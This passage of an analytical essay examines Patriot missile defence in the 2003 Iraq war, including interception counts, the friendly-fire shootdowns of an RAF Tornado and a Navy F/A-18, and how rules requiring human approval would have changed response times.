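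The targets were also easier than in 1991. *Patriots* (2003) reports that Victoria Samson, an analyst at the Center for Defense Information in Washington, pointed out in May 2003 that the missiles Patriot faced were slower than Scuds and easier to hit. The Defense Science Board accepted that the Iraqi missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds had. But it still called them "somewhat stressing targets" because they came from close by and the coalition wanted to protect large areas and hit the missiles high up.

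### The missiles that no battery engaged

Samson's sharper criticism was about the missiles that Patriot never fired at. In October 2003 she went through the 32nd Command's history, which listed 23 Iraqi launches. *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) subtracts the nine interceptions, one missile that blew itself up soon after launch and four that were out of Patriot's range. That left nine that, in her view, Patriot should have intercepted. By her count, it stopped half of the 18 missiles it could have stopped.

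The command gave no official explanation for those nine. According to the Arms Control Association, the command's history implied that crews did not fire at three or more of them because they were not heading for anything important. In April, a Central Command spokesperson had told Boese that batteries did not fire at six missiles because of where the computer predicted they would land. Green put the total at about 20 attacks, some of them "not engageable".

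Lennox's figures partly fill the gap. He reported 18 launches between 20 March and 4 April, 13 of them ballistic missiles or large rockets and the other five probably cruise missiles. Of the 13, Patriot intercepted nine, one exploded at launch and three were heading for empty desert or the sea. If his 18 are all on the command's list, and the four missiles out of Patriot's range are not among them, then Samson's nine are three harmless ballistic missiles, five cruise missiles and one unexplained missile. The totals fit, but nobody has published a list confirming this breakdown, and Central Command's count of six harmless missiles does not fit it neatly.

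On this reading, Samson was wrong to treat all nine as failures. A battery that ignores a missile falling into empty desert is doing its job, saving interceptors and avoiding a shot that could hit something friendly. She was right that "nine for nine" leaves out any missile that Patriot never detected, which matters most for the cruise missiles.

A cruise missile flies low, under power throughout its flight, and can turn. Radar travels in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the earth hides anything low and distant. A ballistic missile fired from 150 kilometres away comes into view once it has climbed a little over a kilometre. A cruise missile flying 30 metres above flat ground comes into view at only about 30 kilometres. At close to the speed of sound, that gives less than two minutes' warning, provided the radar is pointing the right way and the computer picks the missile out.

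On 20 March an old Chinese-designed Seersucker missile landed just outside Camp Commando, the Marines' headquarters in Kuwait. It left a crater 50 feet wide and shook the hardened command post. A slightly more accurate shot could have done much more harm. Another Seersucker landed in the harbour beside a Kuwait City shopping mall on 29 March, and the U.S. Air Force's *Bomb kills U.S. troops near Najaf; Iraqi missile damages Kuwait City mall* reported the damage to the mall. Samson counted two minor injuries from the two missiles and said that neither had appeared on Patriot's radars.

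The 32nd Command dismissed several of these attacks as ineffective, but it admitted that more of them "may have forced us to change our tactics". Such a change would have put coalition aircraft at risk. Patriot was not assigned to shoot at aircraft in this war, but a cruise missile can look very like one on radar, and batteries searching for low, fast objects coming out of Iraq would also have detected many coalition jets returning to base.

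### The brigade headquarters, 7 April

The deadliest missile strike of the invasion hit a headquarters inside Iraq. On 7 April the 3rd Infantry Division's 2nd Brigade sent its tanks into the centre of Baghdad, while its operations centre stayed in a walled compound 18 miles to the south, where it had moved the day before. At about 11 am the missile exploded among the parked vehicles. Three days later, Lowery (2003) wrote in *TOC back up after Iraqi missile hit* that it had killed two soldiers and two journalists and wounded 17 soldiers. A third soldier, Corporal Henry Brown, later died of his burns, bringing the death toll to five. The brigade also lost 16 vehicles and six trailers.

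Officers at the scene could not say that day whether a rocket-propelled grenade or an artillery shell had hit the headquarters, according to PBS's *Rocket Attack Hits Assault HQ, At Least Four Killed* (2003), though a divisional spokesman mentioned "some sort of a rocket" and another officer described a sizeable crater. The Army Times' *The stars born on Highway 8* (2023), based on interviews with the brigade's officers, found that the type of missile was still uncertain twenty years later, although one of its photo captions calls it a ballistic missile.

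It is just as unclear whether any Patriot could have stopped the missile. Some batteries had moved into Iraq with the troops, and there were Patriots south of Baghdad by late March. But one officer thought the missile might have come from the south, in which case a battery facing Baghdad would have been pointing away from it. This missile may be one of the four that the command counted as out of Patriot's range.

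According to the Defense Science Board's summary, none of the attacking ballistic missiles caused damage or loss of life to coalition forces. That can be true only if the weapon of 7 April was not a ballistic missile, or if the Board counted only missiles aimed at areas Patriot had orders to defend. Either way, the strike belongs outside the "nine for nine" score and is not evidence that Patriot failed. The official account of how well missile defence worked therefore omits the five deaths.

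The strike also gives some idea of what a hit on Camp Doha might have meant. The 2nd Brigade's operations centre was working again within an hour, and its executive officer said the attack "didn't stop a darn thing". But he had walked away from his vehicle shortly before the missile landed next to it, and the brigade commander was in Baghdad with the tanks. A hit on Camp Doha might have disrupted command more, because the commander and his senior staff were all in the building.

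### What the interceptions were worth

The Army's 2004 announcement said that Patriot "undoubtedly saved many lives". It very likely saved some, but the number depends on what each missile would have hit.

At the 1991 average of about 0.6 deaths for each Scud in the Saudi theatre, nine missiles would have killed five or six people. Inaccurate missiles mostly miss crowded places, even when they land inside a defended area. If one in three had hit a place as crowded as the brigade's compound and killed five people, the nine would have killed about 15. If all nine had done so, the total would have been 45, but that is far too high to expect. One direct hit on a full barracks, like the one at Dhahran, could have killed more than 15 people by itself.

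Five to fifteen deaths is therefore a reasonable guess, with a small chance of something far worse. The nine missiles would have matched the three aircrew deaths caused by Patriot if they had killed one person for every three that landed, and both the 1991 average and the 7 April strike suggest they would have killed more than that. The 7 April figure also gives a middle value for the rule of thumb from earlier sections. If a missile that gets through kills five people and a mistaken shot kills a Tornado's crew of two, a battery should fire once the chance that its target is a missile passes two in seven, a threshold too high to justify firing at anything merely suspicious.

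These calculations cover the whole benefit of having Patriot as a missile defence. The benefit of automatic mode is limited to the interceptions that a crew approving each shot would have been too slow to make.

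## The two aircraft shot down and the controls added after each

At 2.48 am on 23 March 2003, less than three days after the first interceptions over Kuwait, an American Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning with other coalition aircraft from a mission over Iraq. The Tornado, the second of a pair, had just begun its descent to Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait, and was about five and a half kilometres up when the interceptor hit it. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

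### One minute to decide

The battery's main job was to protect ground troops, and its crew was watching for ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence, the symbol that appeared on the screen meant that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were so broad that they included a jet starting its descent into Ali Al Salem. The crew sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired under the self-defence rule, which let them do so without asking for permission.

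The Tornado didn't answer because its IFF equipment had a fault. Ground staff had tested the encrypted Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. But the RAF's board of inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The board thought the most likely cause was a power supply failure, and some failures of that kind might produce no warning in the cockpit. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times, and the board rejected the idea that he had turned the equipment off. Since the crew didn't know about the fault, they had no reason to follow the procedure for aircraft with a broken IFF.

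The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. It could send Mode 4 queries but, possibly because of these poor links, did not have the Mode 1 codes that every coalition aircraft was using. The board treated the missing codes as a contributory factor, though a power failure might have stopped the Tornado from replying in either mode. The board also thought a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

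Airspace planners also contributed to the shootdown. The Tornado kept to the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft, and the board thought it might have taken a different route if the planners had allowed for the Patriots' positions and range.

The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have relabelled the Tornado as its flight path changed. An aircraft coming in to land levels off and turns, while an anti-radiation missile keeps heading for the radar. The board had evidence from the Tornado's data recorder, the wreckage, and British and American witnesses, but its published findings don't include how long the crew would have needed to wait. They had at most a minute, less the time an interceptor would need to reach a real missile. Their training had not encouraged them to use that time, and had concentrated on generic threats at the expense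 of false alarms.

Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, but that was very unlikely. Anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft, and Iraqi jets never counterattacked during the invasion, according to an article on the website Trench Art that draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war. A crew with one radar and a poor radio link couldn't be sure of that at 2.48 in the morning, though an Air Force controller with a view of the whole sky very probably could have been.

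NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that on 24 March a US Air Force F-16 pilot, believing a radar had locked on to him, fired an anti-radiation missile and damaged the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt, so this real anti-radiation missile strike on a Patriot battery killed fewer people than the shot fired at the Tornado to prevent one.

### Who fired at the Tornado

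Official findings indicate that the Patriot crew fired the missile that hit the Tornado, although accounts of the 2003 shootdowns often say the system fired by itself in both cases. The Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that the American investigation also found that the crew fired, and that it followed the procedures and rules then in force. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who reported the British findings to Parliament, blamed the battery's misidentification and did not mention automatic fire.

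Some of the confusion comes from the word "autonomous". In the British findings, it describes a battery working without its normal links to battalion headquarters. A person can still approve every shot in such a battery. Flight International (2004) reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode", which a reader could easily take to mean that the computer was in charge.

The evidence that Patriot engaged the Tornado automatically is indirect. Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's decision to switch Patriot to automatic mode and assume that nothing else had to change. He also writes that a later order let the system "remain" in automatic mode, which suggests that batteries were generally using it when the Tornado was shot down. But a battery could engage ballistic missiles automatically and leave other targets to the crew, and Hawley never claims that the computer launched at the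 Tornado.

A person probably authorised the shot at the Tornado. The board wrote of a minute "to decide whether to engage", and its criticism of the crew for firing too soon makes most sense if the crew did the firing. The published findings don't specify the mode, however, so the computer may have been about to launch and the crew let it. If a person did authorise the shot, human control failed. Turning off automatic mode would not by itself have saved the aircraft, because the crew had almost nothing to base their decision on except the computer's label.

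### Launchers in standby

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders told batteries to put their launchers in standby but leave the computers in automatic mode. A battery's behaviour now depended on both settings. Hawley, whose account is the main public evidence for the order, says commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before the system could fire.

| Mode | Launchers in standby | Launchers at ready |
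|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch. Someone must bring a launcher to ready and then approve the shot. | No launch until an operator approves it. |
| Automatic | No launch. Once a launcher is at ready, the computer fires at any track that already qualifies. | The computer fires unless an operator stops it. |

The order moved batteries from the bottom right of the table to the bottom left. It suited commanders who were worried about both kinds of mistake, because the radar and computer kept working and a battery lost only the time it took to bring a launcher up. The RAF board's finding later supported this short delay, since a few more seconds might have let the computer correct its label for the Tornado.

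Hawley places the order after the Tornado's loss but gives no date and no list of batteries. It was almost certainly in force by the night of 2 April for the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, which shot down the F/A-18. Central Command's summary, quoted by NBC News, records that a command centre had to tell a battery to go "to launch status" that night, which would have been unnecessary if its launchers were already there. The order therefore began between 23 March and 2 April. Hawley's general reference to "fire units" suggests that it went beyond one battalion, but it is unknown whether it reached every American battery or any Kuwaiti one.

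The date of the order matters because five of the nine interceptions came after the Tornado was lost. If commanders gave the order within hours, batteries may have made up to five interceptions with launchers that started in standby. Central Command had counted six interceptions by 24 March and eight by 27 March, so an order given after the 24 March count could cover three at most, and one given after 27 March probably only one. Each interception under the order would show that a battery could bring a launcher out of standby in time to hit a missile, but based on the public record, there could have been anywhere from none to five.

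The standby order added a step before firing, but it didn't address the other things that had gone wrong with the Tornado. It gave the person taking that step no new information about the target, and it didn't change who could authorise a shot. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter embedded with the 5th Battalion, saw no change in its rules of engagement. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) describes the Patriots as being on "weapons free", by which he means that a battalion could launch without approval from above. The second look would therefore come from the same battalion, using the same tracks.

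The crews also drew a misleading lesson from the first shootdown. The battalion's Echo Battery heard early on that the two dead airmen were at fault, and press reports later claimed they had failed to turn on their IFF. A Patriot crew that believed this had no particular reason to distrust its own screen.

### Missiles that were not there

Echo Battery already had other reasons to distrust the system. In the weeks before the invasion, Riggs watched the battalion's radars in Kuwait show friendly aircraft as enemy ballistic missiles and, more often, show missiles where there was nothing. In one case, soldiers in the battalion's operations centre were watching what looked like an incoming missile when a Raytheon employee threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. They told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18, the type of aircraft the battalion shot down in April.

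Commanders and soldiers said they had never seen anything like these false missile tracks before Kuwait. One officer wrote daily reports about them for higher command. The battalion commander, Lieutenant Colonel Joe Fischetti, demanded an explanation from a Raytheon representative. The company's trainer could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise telling them from real ones.

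A battery in Jordan had met the same problem before the invasion. An Army briefing that Riggs quotes concluded that telling the other batteries could have reduced the trouble. The U.S. Army's information paper of September 2003 found that Patriot sites in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan did not tell each other about anomalies. The pilots knew even less. According to his father, Lieutenant Nathan White, who flew F/A-18s from the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, heard only that a Patriot had shot down a Tornado. In an email to his mother, he wrote about keeping clear of the Patriot batteries.

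Theodore Postol, the MIT physicist who had disputed Patriot's record in 1991, offered an explanation for the false missiles. A radar measures distance by timing its own pulse's trip to an object and back. When two similar radars work near each other in the same mode, a pulse from the second can bounce off an aircraft and reach the first, which mistakes it for its own echo. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, gives the error as

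extra distance = ½ (c × Δt + ΔR),

where c is the speed of light, Δt is the gap between the two radars' pulses and ΔR is the difference in the length of the two paths. A total delay of a ten-thousandth of a second, the figure in his example, is enough to put the false object 15 kilometres beyond the real one.

The false object appears in the same direction as the aircraft but farther away, and therefore higher. Ignoring the Earth's curvature, an aircraft 9 kilometres up and 30 kilometres away would also produce a false object 13.5 kilometres up and 45 kilometres away. The extra distance can change from moment to moment, so the false object's speed can differ from the aircraft's. Postol calculated that for some aircraft heights and some distances between radars, the false object's height, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of a short-range missile such as the Al Samoud.

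Postol called this an informed guess in his title, which is fair. He had to estimate where the batteries were, and his diagram shows how an error could happen but doesn't prove that it did. His explanation fits what the soldiers saw, including their sense that the problem was new, because in 2003 the Army packed many Patriot radars into a small area. It is also consistent with Hawley's statement that radar interference caused the false track in the F/A-18 case.

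### The F/A-18 near Karbala

White was flying one of two F/A-18s returning to the Kitty Hawk from central Iraq on 2 April. His aircraft was lost at about 11.30 pm, according to a Central Command release quoted in AFP's *Patriot missile may have downed missing warplane* (2003). American troops were then pushing towards Baghdad through the Karbala Gap, a narrow stretch of ground where the battalion's intelligence briefings had predicted heavy attacks with chemical warheads.

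According to Central Command's summary, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which also classified it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that it was the target. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

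Riggs had left Echo Battery by then, but his Army sources described what the crew saw. The track had the signs of a real missile that a careful crew would look for. It looked nothing like the false missiles the crew had learned to recognise, several batteries appeared to be following it, and the computer showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on Echo's own position.

Agreement between radars is strong evidence only if their errors have different causes. Suppose that, before any report, the odds that an object is a missile are 1 to 99, and that a battery is 30 times as likely to report a missile when there is one than when there is not. After one report the odds are 30 to 99, or a 23 per cent chance. A second, independent report raises them to 900 to 99, or about 90 per cent. But if the same interference produced both reports, the chance is still 23 per cent. These numbers are invented,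 but Central Command described a similar jump from doubt to near certainty. If Postol was right, having more Patriot radars nearby made false tracks more likely and also made them look better confirmed.

An operator in Echo's crew could also press a tab to see the track's flight data, which showed whether it was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. According to Riggs's sources, the interceptors launched before anyone could do this.

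### "Bring your launchers to ready"

The command centre's tactical director, the officer running the battalion's air battle, had given the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director wanted only to prepare for a shot. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the computer already had a track that qualified as a target. Only the launchers' standby status kept it from firing. When a launcher came to ready, the computer launched two interceptors.

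In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have done what the director meant. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush, a kind of mistake described in research Hawley had cited in 1994. The standby order made that mistake more dangerous because it left the batteries in automatic mode, with no visible effect until someone changed the launchers' status.

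Central Command's summary raises a doubt about this account. NBC News quotes it as finding that the command centre's staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which suggests that they intended to shoot. The Post reported that the centre ordered the launch. But the summary also records that the centre broke procedure by ordering the battery to launch status, and it doesn't describe a separate order to fire. Hawley had read documents from the official inquiries, and his version better explains how an order about launchers could have led to the firing of two interceptors. The director may well have expected to fire a few seconds later. Even so, the order removed the last chance to take the second look that the standby order was supposed to provide.

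White radioed that he could see the launches, two white flashes in his night-vision equipment, and tried to evade. Navy officials told his father that the interceptors destroyed the aircraft in less than ten seconds. A soldier could in principle have pressed "hold fire" in that time, but would first have had to doubt that the target was a missile when the whole battalion believed it was one.

In 2007 Hawley wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. He later gave a more precise account, in which the battery fired at a false track with no missile behind it and a PAC-3's own radar found the F/A-18 instead. Hawley attributes this to the aircraft being in the wrong place at the wrong time. If the false track arose as Postol suggests, the encounter was less of a coincidence, because the aircraft would have been on the line from the radar towards the false track,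 and an interceptor heading that way could easily have passed close to it.

The control station's screens showed a destroyed missile, and Riggs's sources described the crews as euphoric. Hawley doubts the launch crew knew for certain what it had hit.

About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery had been tracking the other F/A-18 as an unknown aircraft when its symbol suddenly changed to that of a ballistic missile. Riggs's sources said that Alpha had orders to launch, but that its officers waited and looked more closely at the flight data. They recognised the mistake and held their fire. Alpha was farther to the rear and had more time to check than Echo, which believed that a missile was seconds from landing on it.

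Riggs reports another near miss the next day. Echo's radar showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once, and the battery had lost contact with the command centre. It still had authority to fire without that contact, but its officers didn't trust the system and did nothing. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft. If Echo's launchers had been at ready in automatic mode, the computer could have started firing at them.

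These details come from unnamed soldiers, and nobody can check them against a recording because none of the battalion's data recorders was working. The soldiers also had an interest in blaming the equipment. But their account agrees with Central Command's summary on the main sequence of events. The story of Alpha Battery is also awkward for the Army, as well as flattering to the officers involved, because it implies an order to shoot at a second American aircraft.

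### The Air Force takes the decision away

After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew all engagement authority from the Patriot units, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that a battery could now fire only when an Air Force controller specifically authorised the shot, but he does not say when this rule took effect. If Riggs's sources were right that Echo could have fired on its own the next day, the battery had not yet received the new rule.

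Trench Art describes other measures from the same period. Commanders barred crews from putting their launchers in fully automatic modes, which prevented the kind of automatic launch that had killed White. They also told pilots to use unencrypted IFF because it was more reliable. This would help only if batteries had loaded the codes, and the battery that shot down the Tornado had not.

The withdrawal would have prevented the Tornado shootdown if the battery had obeyed it. It would probably have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown too, provided the controller had a better picture than the battalion did. It protected aircraft by giving the decision to the people most likely to know where they were. It also slowed the response to ballistic missiles, and a briefing slide from the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command, which Postol reproduces, helps to show by how much. On the slide, it takes about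 40 seconds after the launch of an Al Samoud or Ababil-100 for the missile to clear the horizon and its track to reach the services' shared data network, and another 20 for the best track. The Army drew up that timetable for warning troops, but a controller asked to approve a shot would have needed much the same information.

So about a minute passes after a missile's launch before anyone can sensibly ask for permission to fire. On the earlier estimates, a battery facing a missile from 100 kilometres away had to fire within about 112 seconds of that launch, which leaves 52 seconds. In the MIT course slides, choosing a launcher and loading data into the interceptor takes 20 seconds. If none of that work could overlap with the request, about 30 seconds remain for a message to reach the Air Force and an answer to come back. The time remaining for that exchange is a little over a minute for a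 missile from 150 kilometres away, and about four seconds for a FROG rocket at its full range.

Hawley concludes that these engagements were often too short for the rule to be practical, and that it effectively took Patriot out of the fight. He is clearly right about missiles fired from close by. Against a missile from near Basra, a controller with an open line and the same track on the screen might just have been able to authorise a launch in time. Many batteries lacked such a connection. The U.S. Army's September 2003 paper listed long-distance communications as a major shortfall in its Patriot brigades, and a battery that lost contact, as Echo did, would have had no lawful way to fire. The U.S. Army later added satellite radio to battalion command centres to link them better with those who held engagement authority.

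Nobody found out how the rule would have worked, because Patriot fired no more interceptors in the war. There may have been more ballistic missiles to shoot, although Hawley calls it lucky that there were none. Lennox's count of Iraqi launches runs to 4 April, and the weapon that hit the 2nd Brigade's headquarters on 7 April may have been a ballistic missile. No account describes a Patriot crew tracking that weapon and waiting for permission to fire, and it may have been out of every battery's reach. But if a battery did have a shot, it probably needed an Air Force controller's approval to take it.

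## Would more human control have let missiles through?

An Air Force controller's permission was the strictest form of human control that commanders tried in the 2003 war, and Patriot never fired under it. They could have chosen that rule, or a milder one, on the first day. Four rules cover most of the possibilities:

- An operator in the control station approves every shot, whatever the target.
- The computer fires at ballistic missiles by itself, but an operator must approve any shot at a supposed anti-radiation missile.
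- The computer stays in automatic mode, but the launchers stay in standby until a commander releases them.
- An Air Force controller gives permission for each shot.

Any of these might delay a battery's response to a real missile by seconds. Whether missiles would have got through depends on the length of that delay and how much time the battery had to spare.

### How many seconds the battery had

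The time available runs from when the battery has a track until the last moment an interceptor can usefully launch. That last moment was worked out earlier for an interceptor that needs 15 seconds to meet the missile 10 kilometres up. The start is less certain. The 32nd Command's timetable puts it about 40 seconds after an Iraqi launch, but it also depends on the radar's range, which Herrera and Foltynova give as 100 kilometres in *How the Patriot Air Defense System Works*. On a 45-degree arc, a missile fired from 130 kilometres away comes within that range about 42 seconds after launch, and one fired from 150 kilometres away after about 66 seconds.

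The table uses whichever start is later. The last column also subtracts the 20 seconds that the MIT course slides allow for preparing an interceptor.

| Distance | Track available | Latest moment to fire | Window | Left for people to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 km (FROG-7 rocket) | 40 s | 84 s | 44 s | 24 s |
| 100 km | 40 s | 112 s | 72 s | 52 s |
| 130 km | 42 s | 134 s | 92 s | 72 s |
| 150 km | 66 s | 147 s | 81 s | 61 s |

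The longest flight doesn't give the longest window, because a radar with a reach of 100 kilometres misses more than a third of it.

These figures could easily be wrong by 20 seconds in either direction. If the interceptor needs 25 seconds instead of 15, the crew has ten seconds less. If Iraq fired on a flatter path, at 35 degrees, the window at 150 kilometres shrinks from 81 seconds to about 64. But Herrera and Foltynova give less than nine seconds for preparing a missile to fire, which would give the crew 11 more seconds. Meeting the missile at 5 kilometres instead of 10 would add another seven to nine. If the radar could detect missiles well beyond 100 kilometres, the crew would gain up to 26 seconds against the longest shots.

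Most of Iraq's missiles flew between 100 and 150 kilometres, so people usually had about 50 to 70 seconds to decide, which is short but leaves some time for human judgement.

### An operator approves every shot

The MIT slides allow 10 to 60 seconds for a crew to identify a target, and requiring approval would have added most of that time. A later Patriot officer, First Lieutenant Justyne Foster, told U.S. Air Forces Central that operators have "as little as 30 seconds" to decide on a threat. Her figure is the time available, and it fits the short end of the table.

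A crew that checked each target for 30 seconds would have fired in time at every missile in the table except the FROG, and at the FROG too if the quicker loading figure is right. A crew that took the full 60 seconds would have been too late at 100 kilometres and borderline at 150. So a prompt crew would probably have got a first shot at all nine missiles, while a slow one would probably have been too late for one or more.

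With more human control, a battery would more likely have lost its second shot than its first. In automatic mode, a battery facing a missile from 100 kilometres away could fire about 60 seconds after the Iraqi launch. If interceptors average a kilometre per second, a round figure for illustration, the first pair would meet the missile at about 98 seconds, and after a miss the battery would have some 14 seconds to fire again. If an operator first spent 30 seconds on a check, the pair would arrive at about 115 seconds, too late to fire again. Against a missile from near Basra, the battery would still have a few seconds to fire again after such a check.

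The battery at Camp Thunder did fire an extra interceptor on 20 March. NBC News quotes the White House budget chief, Mitchell Daniels, as saying that American forces fired 22 Patriots during the war. That total matches two interceptors for each of the nine missiles, one extra at Camp Thunder, two at the F/A-18 and one at the Tornado. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that batteries needed an extra interceptor about once in nine engagements.

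If each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting, as in the earlier example, a pair stops a missile 91 per cent of the time. Firing one more if both miss raises that to about 97 per cent, and firing another pair raises it to about 99. If an operator's delay leaves time for only the first attempt, the chance of stopping the missile is therefore about six to eight percentage points lower.

Requiring human approval to fire might have saved the F/A-18's pilot. In semi-automatic mode, the order to bring launchers to ready could not have fired anything by itself, and someone would have had a chance to check the track's flight data first. But the crew was sure that a missile was about to hit them, so the chance of a refusal seems at best about even.

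The Tornado would probably have been no safer, since a person had most likely approved that shot anyway.

### Approval only for supposed anti-radiation missiles

The second rule would not have prevented any interceptions. Patriot would still have fired automatically at any track labelled as a ballistic missile, at the same second and with the same chance of another shot. The nine Iraqi missiles that were intercepted carried that label, so requiring an operator's consent for other kinds of shot would not have delayed those interceptions.

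This rule could indirectly let a missile through in two ways. The computer might mislabel a ballistic missile as an anti-radiation missile and then wait for a person to decide, or a real anti-radiation missile might destroy the radar while the crew hesitates, leaving the battery unable to detect the next attack. The public record has no example of the first. Iraq never caused the second, since the one anti-radiation missile known to have hit a Patriot radar came from an American F-16, and no account of the war links that damage to an Iraqi missile getting through.

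The rule alone, though, is weak protection for the Tornado, because the battery was probably already following something close to it. To make a difference, it would need either a compulsory wait, in which the crew holds fire while the track keeps coming and checks whether it starts to behave like an aircraft, or a second opinion from outside the battery. Either would have used up part of the crew's one minute and put some of the risk on the soldiers beside the radar.

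Suppose a real anti-radiation missile would have killed two soldiers, as many as a Tornado's crew. Firing would then have been the better choice only if the track was more likely than not to be a real missile. Iraqi jets weren't flying, so it very probably wasn't, and holding fire would have been the better choice.

The F/A-18 would have gained nothing from this rule, because its label was the other one.

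### Standby launchers and outside permission

With launchers in standby, the delay depends on when the commander releases them. If he does so as soon as a launch warning arrives, the launchers can be ready before the crew has a track, and the shot is not delayed. The battery that defended Camp Doha on 27 March had a warning, but others often did not. The U.S. Army's information paper of September 2003 lists a failure to receive early warning of ballistic missiles through the main data link or the Army's own field telephone and data network. Without a warning, someone has to report the track, and the commander has to decide, give the order and wait for an operator to carry it out. No official figure for this delay is public, but 10 to 30 seconds is a reasonable guess. Like an operator's check, it would reduce the time available for a second shot.

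Keeping launchers on standby delays firing, which can help an aircraft even if nobody uses the extra time well. If the Tornado's battery had needed a commander to release its launchers over its poor radio link, the computer might have had time to correct the label. But the F/A-18's pilot was killed even though the launchers started from standby.

Requiring permission from an Air Force controller is the slowest rule. The earlier estimate left about 30 seconds for the request and answer against a missile fired from 100 kilometres away. For one fired from 150 kilometres, it left a little over a minute, or about 40 seconds if the radar's range is really 100 kilometres. A practised controller on an open line could answer in that time. Many batteries had no such line, and each step in the chain between them and the Air Force would have used some of the time available.

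A controller could very likely have saved the Tornado. The Patriot system misclassified the aircraft but tracked its position correctly, and anyone with the air picture could have seen a group of coalition aircraft returning along that track.

A controller would have had much more trouble with the F/A-18. If Postol was right about the interference between radars, the false missile appeared in the same direction as the aircraft but well beyond it, so a controller who checked the reported position for friendly aircraft would have found none. He couldn't have concluded much from other radars detecting nothing there, because according to the U.S. Army paper, Patriot would probably be the only system to detect a short-range missile. To catch the mistake, he would have had to look for a jet along the line between the battery and the supposed missile, which few people would think of doing in 30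 seconds.

| Rule | Seconds added to a shot at a ballistic missile | Effect on the nine interceptions | Could it have saved the Tornado? | Could it have saved the F/A-18? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator approves every shot | 10 to 60 | First shots survive with a prompt crew; second shots often don't | Unlikely | Perhaps an even chance |
| Approval only for supposed anti-radiation missiles | None | None | Only with a wait or an outside opinion | No |
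| Launchers in standby until released | None with early warning; perhaps 10 to 30 without | Small with warning; similar to operator approval without | Quite possibly, through delay | No, it happened under this rule |
| Air Force controller permits each shot | 30 to more than 60 | Probably some missiles get through | Very likely | Uncertain |

### A person shown the wrong label

Two of the four rules depend directly on a person refusing a shot that the computer recommends, and the Tornado shootdown gives little reason to rely on that. The American Forces Press Service reported that American investigators found no negligence. An attentive crew approved the wrong shot, and another crew seeing the same screen might well have done the same.

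At Karbala, the battery and the command centre above it made the same mistake. According to the Arms Control Association, the 32nd Command's history blamed "cluttered cyberspace" for confusing radars and communications, and said this may have contributed to the loss of the American fighter. An extra operator looking at the same corrupted picture adds very little. The problem is not limited to Patriot or to 2003. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) describes how an officer on the cruiser USS Gettysburg took almost five minutes to order a halt after a friendly-fire report.

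Hawley calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects. That applies mainly to automatic mode, where the operator watches and steps in if needed. An operator who must approve each shot at least has to act, but may still be relying on the same limited information.

Government Executive reported that a Patriot battery was on automatic when it targeted a friendly F-16. Its crew had taken cover, so nobody was at the console to override it. In semi-automatic mode, the battery could not have launched while the crew sheltered. This would have protected the F-16, but it would also have prevented the battery from defending people below against a real missile.

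Still, the record includes cases of crews choosing not to fire. If Riggs's sources are right, Alpha Battery's officers examined the second F/A-18's flight data and held their fire despite an order to shoot. Echo's officers ignored fifteen apparent missiles the following day. CBS-11 News (2004), the Dallas station Riggs worked for, reported hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. If that is right and American forces fired only 22 interceptors, most false tracks did not lead to launches. Some probably vanished too quickly or pointed at empty ground. Crews and launchers in standby may also have prevented some launches, but the public sources don't show how much each factor contributed.

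The officers who refused to fire had either time, as Alpha's did, or a reason for doubt, as Echo's did after so many false missiles. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had neither. A different source of information would have helped them most, followed by a pause.

### Planning for a massed attack

The best argument for automatic fire is that a battery facing several missiles at once has to divide among them the 50 to 70 seconds it could spend on one.

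Patriot's designers had large attacks in mind. According to a 1987 U.S. Army manual, a battalion could have up to 192 missiles ready to fire, to counter large numbers of enemy aircraft. Even Hawley accepts the case for automatic fire against a large salvo of ballistic missiles.

The table shows why. A crew has about 52 seconds to decide whether to fire at a missile launched from 100 kilometres away. If four missiles arrive together, the crew has 13 seconds for each, which is close to the fastest check in the MIT slides. If eight arrive together, it has between six and seven seconds for each, which is only enough time to press the button. Requiring approval then delays the shot without adding any judgement, and a crew that properly checks the first missile will be late firing at the last one.

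Iraq did not launch heavy missile attacks in 2003. By Lennox's count, it launched 13 ballistic missiles or large rockets over 16 days, less than one a day for the whole theatre. The two interceptions on 20 March were about an hour apart. Witnesses at three of the nine engagements each described a single missile. The Defense Science Board task force later called the largely automatic protocol a design "that would be needed for heavy missile attacks" and a poor match for what happened.

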